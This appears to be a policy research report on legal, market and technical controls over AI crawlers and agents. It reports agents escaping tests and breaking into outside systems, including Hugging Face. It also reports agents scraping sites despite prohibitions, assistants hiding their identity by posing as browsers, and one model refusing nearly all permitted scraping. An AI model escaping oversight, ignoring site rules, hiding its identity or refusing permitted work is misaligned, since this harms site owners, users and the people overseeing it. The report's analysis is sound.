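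Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about how OpenAI understood robots.txt and how the industry treated it. Stein refused, and MLex's *Ziff Davis denied another chance in US copyright case against OpenAI* (2025) reports that he thought the changes would be futile. These are one trial judge's rulings, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) reports that other plaintiffs were making the same argument in several cases at the time.

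The rulings leave open whether the copying was lawful. OpenAI did not ask Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's main claims of copyright infringement, and those went ahead, but he dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment. Federal copyright law overrides such claims when they concern the use of copyrighted work. A publisher therefore can't claim unjust enrichment against a company that trains on its articles, though such a claim may still work for other kinds of harm.

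For an American site owner who wants protection under this statute, a password or a paywall fits the definition much better, since a visitor has to supply something to get past it. Contract law is another option, and Amazon has turned to it since Perplexity won its appeal. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms and to obtain customers' conspicuous consent. They also recommend keeping records of warning letters, technical blocks and attempts to get around those blocks, which would make a breach easier to prove.

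### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, says its AI Office can now request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. The office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

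The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a provider with turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. If a €3 million safety measure would prevent such a fine, the provider should pay for it once the chance of being fined without it exceeds 1%.

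That chance depends partly on how many people the AI Office has. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The office's first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed over the summer that agents had escaped from tests and entered other organizations' systems. In October the office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

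As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Act may not apply to some of the most dangerous agents until their developers release them, even if the agents have already damaged someone else's systems.

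### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was in the position of a site owner, since it had neither built nor sent the agents. The suit therefore tests whether a developer can be liable for harm its agents do to outsiders.

California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. It also argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. The nuisance argument matters much more to site owners, because if the state won only on deception, a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less, without making its agents any safer.

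Foreseeability will probably be central. In its complaint, the state calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer with that record can reasonably expect its agents to attack somebody, even if it may not know which company. These episodes help the state most if many of them came before the break-in in July.

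OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply could help OpenAI argue that even careful developers can't fully prevent such incidents, but it also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. This could deter other developers, but the state is not seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf.

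Even a complete victory would leave a lot undecided. The court need not divide responsibility between a developer, an operator and a user, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents and no customer had sent them. A break-in is also far more serious than ignoring robots.txt or skipping a shop's form, so a ruling that an attack on a server is a public nuisance would do little to help Burzio.

### Open models, foreign operators and slow courts

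An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall or retrain them, and the person running one may be impossible to find. The EU code reflects this. Its signatories agree to forbid copyright-infringing uses in their terms, but for models under free and open-source licenses they agree only to alert users that such uses are prohibited.

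Supporters of liability can reply that even an anonymous operator usually depends on other companies. It may rent a server, and an agent that buys things needs a means of payment. Lawmakers could put duties on those companies, as financial regulators do with the brokers who connect trading algorithms to an exchange. This wouldn't stop someone from running a scraper on a home computer, so sites would still need gates. But if liability deters misconduct by the large operators, sites would have fewer agents to guard against.

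Foreign operators are hard to punish mainly when they have no business or assets in the country seeking to punish them. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, but they sell in Europe, so the Commission can threaten their income there. In its October requests, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU. An operator with no European customers or assets could ignore a fine unless its own government helped to collect it.

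Courts are also slow, and delay weakens deterrence. If an operator discounts future costs by 10% a year, a penalty of 100 due in five years is worth about 62 today. To deter a breach worth 10 to the operator, the chance of detection must then be about 16% rather than 10%. California has moved fairly fast so far. The California Attorney General's Office announced its investigation in August and served the subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The suit came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but a judgment could still be years away.

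The threat of a judgment can change behavior sooner. OpenAI says that since the break-in it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. It did some of this while under investigation, but it also had customers to reassure, so it is hard to know how much was due to the law.

An operator may replace its model several times before a court rules on what the original did. A ruling that an agent must ask before it spends a customer's money would apply equally to the replacements. Developers could also train their models to follow the law, though a court would still need someone to hold responsible when the training failed.

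## Do web crawlers and AI fetchers obey published rules?

Whether published rules are enough depends on how many operators follow them. Server logs help show this because they record which pages each visitor requested and whether it requested robots.txt first. But people who define "compliance" differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

### What to count

Suppose a shop's robots.txt forbids every page, and ten bots visit in one day. Eight of them request the file, find the ban and leave. Another reads the file and takes 50 pages anyway. The last one never looks at the file and takes 141 pages. The log now holds 200 requests, and all of these statements about it are true:

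- 90% of the bots read the file (9 of 10).
- 89% of the bots that read it obeyed it (8 of 9).
- 80% of all the bots obeyed it (8 of 10).
- 4.5% of the requests complied (the nine for robots.txt itself, which any bot may fetch).

The rate per request is so low because an obedient bot leaves after one request, while a disobedient one keeps adding to the log.

On a site with few restrictions, the share of requests that comply can instead overstate how many bots obey the rules. Suppose the shop closes only its wholesale pages to bots. The same two bots fetch 191 of those pages, and the ten bots together fetch 10,000 permitted pages. Then 98% of requests comply, even though two of the ten bots ignored the rule.

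### One university site, four sets of rules

In early 2025, researchers collected 40 days of logs from 36 of their university's websites. The logs held about 3.9 million requests, including visits from 130 bots that gave a recognizable name. Two of these bots, Apple's Applebot and the Chinese search crawler YisouSpider, made 30% of all requests.

The researchers also ran an experiment on one busy site. For two weeks in January it kept its usual robots.txt, which closed only a secure area and two error pages. The site then used three stricter files for two weeks each:

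1. Every bot had to wait 30 seconds between requests. The line for this, `Crawl-delay`, is widely used but isn't part of the official standard.
2. Most bots could fetch only the pages under `/page-data/`.
3. Most bots could fetch nothing except robots.txt.

At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and bingbot.

For the delay, the researchers calculated the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and for the other two files, the share of requests that went to permitted pages. They weighted the averages by requests, so busier bots counted for more.

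| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-triggered AI fetchers | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| AI training crawlers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary search crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| SEO crawlers, which study how sites rank in search | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Link-preview and feed fetchers | 92.7% | 27.7% | 37.7% |
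| Brand and market monitors | 80.9% | 37.2% | 9.4% |
| Headless browsers, which scripts run without a visible window | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Other | 48.6% | 11.9% | 1.6% |
| All | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

The researchers concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The bottom row fits that conclusion, but bots could easily meet the 30-second delay by accident. A bot that visited only once counted as compliant, and many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between requests under the usual file.

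In the top two rows, training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers complied far more with the total ban than with the file that left one section open. This is odd, because a bot that obeys a total ban should also obey a partial one. Perhaps some bots handle a plain ban better than a ban with an exception. The experiment also tested each file only once, so a change in one busy bot's behavior during those two weeks could have caused the difference.

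The overall rate also depends on how the nine types are weighted. Headless browsers, ordinary search crawlers and the "other" group made about two thirds of the scored requests during the total ban. If each type counted equally, the rate would be 38% instead of 26%.

During the ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. Some of these still complied to some extent, perhaps because they had a stored copy. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, made notable efforts to follow each new file. BrightEdge, which promises to respect robots.txt, scored low for compliance.

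The ban barely changed the site's total traffic, which was 113,601 visits under the usual file and 113,060 under the ban. The bots the researchers scored made only about 19,000 requests during the ban. The rest presumably came from people, bots too rare to score, and software that didn't give a recognizable name.

### A controlled test of AI crawlers

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that the best-known AI crawlers behaved much better. They built two small websites whose rules barred AI crawlers from every page, one using a `*` group and the other listing each crawler by name. They then waited six months, from September 2024 to March 2025.

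Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them obeyed robots.txt. The seven included crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta, as well as Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but ignored it. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it. That visit was odd because ChatGPT-User is supposed to visit only when a user asks, and nobody on the team had asked.

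In November 2024, the team sent AI assistants to the sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read the file and obeyed it. The team also tested apps from ChatGPT's store that retrieve pages with other companies' crawlers. Of the 23 crawlers it found, one obeyed the file and 20 never requested it.

Several differences between the two studies help explain why the seven-in-nine result looks so much better than the university's 26%. Liu and colleagues counted crawlers, so Bytespider was one failure out of nine no matter how many pages it fetched. They also looked only at AI crawlers, and the nine that turned up mostly belonged to large companies, whereas the university scored every bot with a recognizable name. Liu and colleagues kept their rules the same for six months, while the university changed its file every two weeks, so a crawler with an old copy could appear to break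 the rules until it checked again.

The two studies' results are more consistent for individual crawlers. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot complied well in both. The result for the 23 app crawlers also shows that small tests don't always find good compliance, since the outcome depends on whose crawlers the researchers test.

### Sites without a rule

Crawlers can only obey rules that site owners have published, and many owners who want a rule don't have one. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online. More than 97% wanted some way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After learning what it was, 77% of that group doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a "polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright law had not stopped.

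Many artists also can't edit their site's robots.txt file. The team examined the websites of more than 1,100 professional artists and found that over three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a button for asking AI crawlers to stay away, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had switched it on.

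*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing systems and search-optimization tools, rather than site owners, generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A low rate of violations across the web could therefore mean either that crawlers obey the rules or that few owners have forbidden anything.

Liu and colleagues also measured active blocking, in which a server refuses the request. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites under the name of an ordinary browser and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. About 14% of the sites refused requests made under the Anthropic names. Only 2% of those sites named the same crawlers in robots.txt, so researchers who read only robots.txt files would miss most of these refusals.

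The researchers turned on Cloudflare's one-click block for AI bots on their own site. It blocked 17 AI crawler names but let in Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Rule-breaking crawlers like Bytespider were blocked only if their names were on Cloudflare's list, which the company didn't publish. The researchers triggered the blocks just by changing the name they sent, so a crawler could avoid this particular check by changing its own name.

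Blocking also can't replace every rule in robots.txt. Google-Extended, for example, exists only as a name in robots.txt and has no separate crawler that a server could block, so an owner who uses it has to trust Google to respect it.

### What the companies that watch bots report

Most of the more recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. TollBit, for example, sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits when robots.txt appears to fail. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* gives a later TollBit figure of about 30%, and up to 42% for ChatGPT-User.

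The rate is a share of all requests from AI bots that TollBit could identify on the sites it monitors. It can rise without any bot behaving worse. For example, if a publisher adds a rule against a fetcher that already visits its site, the fetcher's later visits count as violations even if its behavior hasn't changed.

The mix of bots has also changed. Digiday reports TollBit data showing that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while requests from bots that fetch pages for answers rose by about 33%. If training crawlers broke rules on 5% of requests and fetchers on 40%, and each group started with 100 requests, the overall violation rate would rise from 22.5% to about 26% as the mix shifted to 85 training requests and 133 fetches. With these invented rates, the change in mix would explain only a small part of a rise from 13% to 30%, and new rules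 or worse behavior would have to explain the rest.

In the first half of 2026, 15% of identified AI page fetchers on European sites reached disallowed URLs, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 30%, which was a share of requests rather than fetchers. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt.

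The share of sites where a fetcher breaks rules can be high even when violations are rare. If a fetcher makes 1,000 requests to each of 100 sites and breaks a rule once on 48 of them, its violation rate is 48% by site but only 0.048% by request. A newer fetcher may also look well behaved because few site owners have named it in their rules. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

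*The Agentic Web Index* from Known Agents reports a much more favorable figure, with bots following robots.txt 98.5% of the time on more than 5,000 websites that use Known Agents' products. That figure covers all types of bots, including search and SEO crawlers, and only 28% of the bot traffic is related to AI. Known Agents sells bot analytics and a tool that writes robots.txt files automatically, so it benefits when the file appears to work.

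Even so, including other bots can't explain the gap with TollBit. If 98.5% is a share of visits, 1.5 of every 100 bot visits are violations, and AI bots make 28 of those 100 visits. If AI bots had committed every violation, their rate would be about 5.4%, still far below TollBit's 30%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the sites each company covers. TollBit's customers are largely publishers, which have reason to forbid a lot because they have articles to protect. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* says that any website can connect for free, which is likely to attract many owners who forbid little. A shop that closes only its wholesale pages, for example, gives crawlers few chances to break its rules.

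### Training crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a page that a user has just asked for. PPC Land summarizes their current positions:

| Operator | Does robots.txt govern its user-triggered fetchers? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the request |
| Perplexity | It takes the same position for Perplexity-User |
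| Google | Its user-triggered fetchers, including Google-Agent, generally ignore the file |
| Anthropic | Claude-User respects it, as do Anthropic's training and search crawlers |

On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the language about complying with robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User. It still treats the file as a way to keep pages out of training and ChatGPT's search results. A site owner who disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User therefore removes her site from ChatGPT's search answers but may still get visits from ChatGPT-User.

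TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the operator has promised to obey the site's rules. This is the right measure for a site owner who wants to know whether her rule works, but it is less useful for judging whether operators keep their promises, since OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will obey these rules.

ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt inconsistently. It complied when Liu and colleagues sent it to their sites in November 2024. During the university's total ban, user-triggered fetchers made 1,126 requests, all for robots.txt itself. But Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found that ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on a server they ran, while OpenAI still promised in its documentation that it would comply. They also found that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot retrieved current information from websites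 that had disallowed them.

Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* tested whether 12 assistants obeyed the file by asking them for pages and reading the server's logs. Only three did, including ChatGPT and Perplexity. OpenAI and Perplexity both say their fetchers may ignore robots.txt, so site owners can't count on them to keep obeying it.

An agent that reads a rule may still not act on it. In *ScrapeBench*, a test presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, AI agents were instructed to scrape 1,626 popular websites that explicitly prohibit scraping. Most agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time, and compliance stayed low even when they checked the site's terms and robots.txt. On 269 sites with no such prohibition, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.8% of the time. Refusing almost everything doesn't follow site owners' wishes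 either, because some of those owners would have welcomed the visit.

These results support the first view in a fairly narrow set of cases. A site owner can reasonably expect the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and a few other large companies to follow robots.txt, but not most user-triggered fetchers or an agent whose user has told it to copy the site. Agents might obey permission manifests more often if ordinary code checked the rules before the model could act, but the compliance figures here cover only robots.txt and terms of service.

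### Why some crawlers obey

Reputation is one possible reason some crawlers obey the rules. A famous company has more to lose from news that it ignored them than an unknown app developer does, which fits the finding that seven of nine crawlers obeyed, compared with one of 23 app crawlers. But the difference could also arise because famous companies are easier to sue and can spare an engineer to write the code that checks the rules. ByteDance is famous too, yet its crawler, Bytespider, did badly in both Liu's test and TollBit's data.

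Operators may also obey the rules because they need sites to keep letting their crawlers in, but the evidence is mixed. In the university experiment, SEO crawlers had the highest average compliance, at about 70% across the three files, and the companies that run them often sell their services to site owners. Ordinary search crawlers averaged only 44%, although their operators need access just as much.

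Site owners and crawlers depend on each other, which weakens an owner's threat to block a crawler. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that more than a third of crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a rule against training can also remove a site from search. Research from Rutgers and Wharton, cited by PPC Land, found that news publishers who disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Cloudflare can make a stronger threat than any single publisher. It says bots that abuse its signals will lose their verified status across its network.

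Legal risk could explain why operators treat training crawlers differently from fetchers. The EU's rules on machine-readable opt-outs cover training, but they don't clearly require an assistant to respect robots.txt when a user asks it to open a page.

The timing complicates this explanation. Liu and colleagues found the large training crawlers obeying more than a year before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act. Companies may already have been worried about copyright, since more than thirty lawsuits were under way. In the United States, OpenAI dropped its promise about ChatGPT-User six days before Judge Stein ruled that ignoring robots.txt wasn't circumvention, so the ruling can't have caused the change.

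What an operator loses by obeying may matter as much as reputation, access or the law. Skipping a page deprives a training crawler of one document among billions, but it may leave a fetcher with nothing to tell the person who asked for the page. This difference alone would make fetchers less likely to obey, even if their operators cared as much about the other three factors as crawler operators do.

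The existing data can't separate these motives, because the large companies that run the best-behaved crawlers have a reputation to protect, need access to many sites and are attractive targets for lawsuits. The data do show that no single motive is enough everywhere. ByteDance's crawler didn't obey even though the company is well known, and the search crawlers didn't obey even though they need pages.

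The university experiment changed only what the rules allowed, so it couldn't show whether crawler operators obey to avoid lawsuits or to avoid being blocked. A better experiment would put the same pages on many new sites and vary one thing at a time. Some sites could ban scraping in their terms of use, which can give an owner grounds to sue when robots.txt does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block*. Others could block any crawler that broke a rule. If obedience rose only on the sites with the new terms, legal risk would be the likely reason.

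### False and missing names

All of these rates depend on knowing which bot made a request, and many bots hide their identity. In Search Engine World's test, only four of the 12 assistants gave an honest name: the three that obeyed the rules, and Mistral, which didn't obey them. Grok posed as browsers on Macs, and its requests came from 17 internet addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave its operating system as Windows NT 11.0, which doesn't exist. DeepSeek and Qwen also posed as browsers.

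A shop owner who saw Grok's visits in her log would probably count them as 17 people. Her figures for AI bots would leave out some of the worst offenders and overstate compliance. The same problem arises when a company uses undeclared crawlers alongside a declared one. In August 2025, as *terms.txt* recounts, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells bot blocking, so it had an interest in the finding.

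TollBit's measured violation rate could be far from the true rate. In the last quarter of 2024, TollBit found that scraping by unidentified software was almost equal to scraping by identified AI bots on the average site. For 100 requests of each kind, TollBit's rate for that quarter implies about three violations among the identified requests. The true rate across all 200 could therefore range from about 1.7%, if no unidentified request broke a rule, to about 52%, if every one did.

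A scraper that falsely calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI look worse, because its violations appear in the log as OpenAI's. During the university experiment, a scraper that called itself Googlebot would have appeared exempt from the ban. Signed requests would expose both impostors, but not a scraper that poses as an ordinary customer.

With assistants, researchers can avoid much of this problem by triggering the visit themselves. They put up a page that nobody else knows about, ask the assistant to read it, and see what requests arrive. They can't trigger a visit from a training crawler this way.

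Cui and colleagues tried to detect training on forbidden pages by asking models to complete sentences from websites that had disallowed the developers' bots. They found that closed models had memorized 382 of the 2,622 sentences and open models had memorized 93. But a developer may have collected a page before the site banned its crawler, or obtained it from someone else. The team found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl's. In such cases, a company could obey the rule for its own crawler and still get the text from Common Crawl.

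## Do fees and market rules change what trading and pricing algorithms do?

Stock exchanges can charge firms for how their algorithms behave because they know which firm's software placed each order, whereas a crawler's operator usually pays nothing for ignoring robots.txt. In 2012, several exchanges began charging firms whose algorithms sent too many orders. Economists have also used simulations to study how a marketplace's rules affect the prices that software learns to set. This evidence is probably the closest thing to a test of charges and limits on AI agents, although trading firms differ from shopping agents in important ways.

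### Finding the right payment

In the first section's example, the shop had to pay an agent more than 2 to use the slower order form. A real shop wouldn't know that figure, but it could find it by making offers. Suppose it knows only that the gap in value between the direct checkout and the form is somewhere between 0 and 6. It offers 3 and the agent uses the form, so the gap is no more than 3. It offers 1.5 and the agent refuses, so the gap is at least 1.5. It offers 2.25 and the agent accepts, so the gap is between 1.5 and 2.25. Three offers have narrowed the range from 6 to 0.75, and ten would narrow it to less than 0.006.

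*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) applied this idea to agents that make a series of decisions. The interested party attaches rewards to certain situations and narrows down the agent's values from its responses. In simulations with up to 20 situations and five actions, the method found good incentives within a few rounds. Even when the agent's values are known, choosing what to reward on a limited budget is hard because it resembles choosing what to pack in a knapsack that can't hold everything.

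The general version by Zhang and colleagues (2009) limits the number of rounds needed. Every change to the environment either achieves the party's current target, which lets it aim higher, or rules out at least one candidate for the agent's values. For example, a party that starts with 50 candidates and whose payoff can range from 0 to 100 needs at most 57 rounds to get within 1 of the best possible result. Up to 50 rounds go to ruling out candidates and seven to raising the target, since halving 100 seven times brings it below 1.

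Both papers assume that the agent won't try to influence later offers, but an operator that sends agents to the same shop every day has good reason to try. Its agent could turn down the offer of 3, which costs it 1 on that visit. The shop would conclude that the gap is above 3 and offer 4.5 next time, 2.5 more than the agent needs.

### Paying agents that learn from experience

Some algorithms adjust their choices according to past results. Researchers often describe them in terms of regret, which is what the best single action would have earned over the whole period minus what the algorithm earned. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero, as it does for many standard learning algorithms.

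Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) asked in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* whether a mediator can move no-regret learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one if it can pay them but not fine them. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two agents exchange bookings in either an old format or a new one. If both use the new format, each earns 1. If both use the old one, each earns 0.5. If their formats differ, neither earns anything. Both agents currently use the old format, and neither will switch alone. The mediator makes two promises:

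- An agent that uses the new format while the other uses the old one receives 1 + *α*, where *α* is a small bonus.
- If both use the new format, each receives only *α*.

Using the new format now earns an agent 1 + *α* whatever the other agent does. Keeping the old format earns 0.5 if the other agent also keeps it and 0 if the other agent switches, so both agents learn to use the new one. The large payment protects an agent that switches first. Once both have switched, the mediator pays only the small bonus.

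The mediator can choose a smaller bonus if the agents interact for longer. For *n* agents whose regret over *T* rounds is at most *R*(*T*), the average payment to each agent per round is at most 2√*ε*, where *ε* = 4*nR*(*T*)/*T*. With two agents and regret of √*T*, this limit is about 0.57 for 10,000 rounds and 0.057 for 100 million. The average payment falls toward zero as *T* grows, but the limit on each agent's total rises from about 5,700 to 5.7 million. No fixed total budget is enough, because agents can collect all of it and go back to the old format without building up much regret.

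The result also requires that the mediator know the agents' payoffs and observe their choices, that the agents value its payments, and that the outcome it wants already be an equilibrium. The stationery shop can't use this method because its agent prefers the direct checkout whatever other agents do, so the shop has to pay more than 2 on every order. When agents act in several steps and the mediator, like most websites, sees only the steps they take, no fixed cap on individual payments is high enough in some games.

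If the mediator doesn't know the agents' values, it can't learn those values by making one offer after another, as the shop did. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a no-regret learner may respond to old payments as well as the current one. An agent that earned a large bonus for using the form last month may keep using it for a while after the bonus ends, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the agent needs no bonus.

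Their solution is to adjust the payments after every choice, lowering the one for the action the agent just took and raising the others, until the agent has no reason to prefer any action. If the agent values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, the payments end up averaging about 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. Each action is then worth 1.5 in total, and the payer can infer from the difference between the payments that the agent values A 0.4 more than B.

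This takes many rounds, and halving the error takes about four times as many. The total payment is roughly proportional to the number of rounds. With several agents, the payer must also send them private signals, and the time needed depends on how many combinations of actions they have. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations.

Giving agents information can be much cheaper than paying them, but there are fewer things it can get them to do. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two agents that decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad, while a mediator that does know sends them public signals. Suppose conditions are good half the time, and when both agents invest, each gains 2 in good conditions and loses 4 in bad ones. If both always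 invested, each would lose 1 per round on average, but they would lose nothing by staying out. No signal can therefore make both invest every time, because they would do better by ignoring it and staying out.

In this example, a bonus slightly above 1 would be enough, but the mediator would have to keep paying it. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games, signals don't work even when combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero. Here, unlike in the booking example, the mediator wants an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. A website that relies on notices faces the same limit, because notices can help an agent find an option that suits it but can't make a worse option better.

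### Charging for orders that don't trade

A trader's order-to-trade ratio is the number of orders it sends to an exchange divided by the number of trades it completes. Market makers can have a high ratio for a good reason. They offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference (the spread), and they have to revise both offers whenever the price moves. Other traders send bursts of orders they never intend to trade on, to slow down their rivals or give a false impression of demand. Exchanges and their other members bear the cost of handling all these messages.

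In September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange introduced a fee of 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each message above 70 per executed order over a month (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018, *Throttling hyperactive robots*). The exchange didn't count orders that rested unchanged for more than a second, changes that improved an order's price or size, or orders that had to be filled immediately or cancelled as messages. It also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so a firm couldn't lower its ratio of messages to executed orders by making many tiny trades.

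Here is an invented market maker that completed 1,000 trades in a month and sent 100,000 messages:

| Type of message | Number | Does it count in Oslo? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that rested for more than a second | 45,000 | No |
| Changes that improved the price or size | 25,000 | No |
| Orders cancelled or made worse within a second | 30,000 | Yes |

Without the exemptions, this trader would have a ratio of 100, exceed the threshold by 30,000 messages, and pay 1,500 kroner. With them, its ratio is 30 and it pays nothing. Another trader with the same number of trades and messages might cancel 95,000 of its orders within a second of placing them. Its ratio would be 95 even with the exemptions, and it would pay 1,250 kroner. Without the exemptions, both traders would pay the same fee.

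They also help a market maker when prices move. If it raises both its offers by the same amount, the higher buying price is an improvement and doesn't count. The change to its selling price can count only if that offer was less than a second old.

### Did the Oslo fee work?

Traders seem to have cut their orders in response to the fee, though it is hard to say by how much. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at each exchange member's ratio in each stock. In May, when the exchange announced the fee, 64 of these ratios were above 50. By September, those 64 had fallen by an average of 36%, while the ratios that had been below 50 had risen by an average of 54%.

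Some of this would probably have happened without a fee, because firms with an unusually high or low ratio in one month tend to have a more ordinary one later. The figures for whole stocks are less clear. In stocks whose ratio had exceeded 70 at least once in 2011, the average fell from 28.3 in the first five months of 2012 to 23.6 that autumn. But it had already fallen from 47.4 the previous autumn, mostly before anyone had heard about the fee. When the researchers compared stocks with high and low ratios, the ratio fell by 11.3 more in the high group, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

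The fee doesn't seem to have harmed the market. The researchers found no significant change in spreads, volatility or depth (the quantity on offer at the quoted prices) in the stocks most exposed to the fee, compared with the others. Traders didn't abandon Oslo for its rivals either. By one measure, the exchange's share of the process by which new information enters stock prices was 76.3% in May and 75.6% in September. These findings are better evidence that Oslo's design was safe than that it was effective, because a fee that changed very little would also have left the market unharmed.

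### Italy, Canada and an American exchange

The Milan exchange had introduced its own fee on April 2, 2012, and the market there became much thinner. Milan counted every order and calculated the order-to-trade ratio each day, so a firm couldn't offset heavy quoting on one day with lighter quoting on others. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from five other eurozone countries over the two months before and after the fee.

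Depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. In the larger stocks, depth at the best prices fell by around 40%. Prices also moved about 45% further over a run of ten trades, which suggests the missing orders had been genuine. If they had been fake, removing them should not have made trading more expensive.

Friederich and Payne found no effect of Italy's fee on spreads. Spreads widened in Italy after the fee, but they widened slightly more in the comparison stocks, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Jørgensen and colleagues cite the study as finding a 15% increase, which its results don't support.

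Italy's market regulator found that the average number of orders per trade dropped from between 30 and 200 to 10 or less. The fee looks too small to have caused such a large drop by itself. It was one euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising in steps to 2.5 cents above 1,000, and was capped at €1,000 a day per firm. A firm that made 1,000 trades a day would reach the cap at 200 orders per trade, and further orders would be free.

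The likely explanation is that the regulator had asked for the fee, and firms feared stricter measures if they ignored it. Very few firms needed to be persuaded, since only seven of roughly 90 members had averaged more than 100 orders per trade, and three would have owed most of the fees. If those few firms caused the loss of depth, as Friederich and Payne suspect, a fee aimed at a few heavy users can affect everyone in the market.

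The lost depth did not reappear on other exchanges. Milan's share of trading in the Italian stocks fell only from 81.7% to 78.7%, and depth also fell in the combined order books of all the electronic exchanges.

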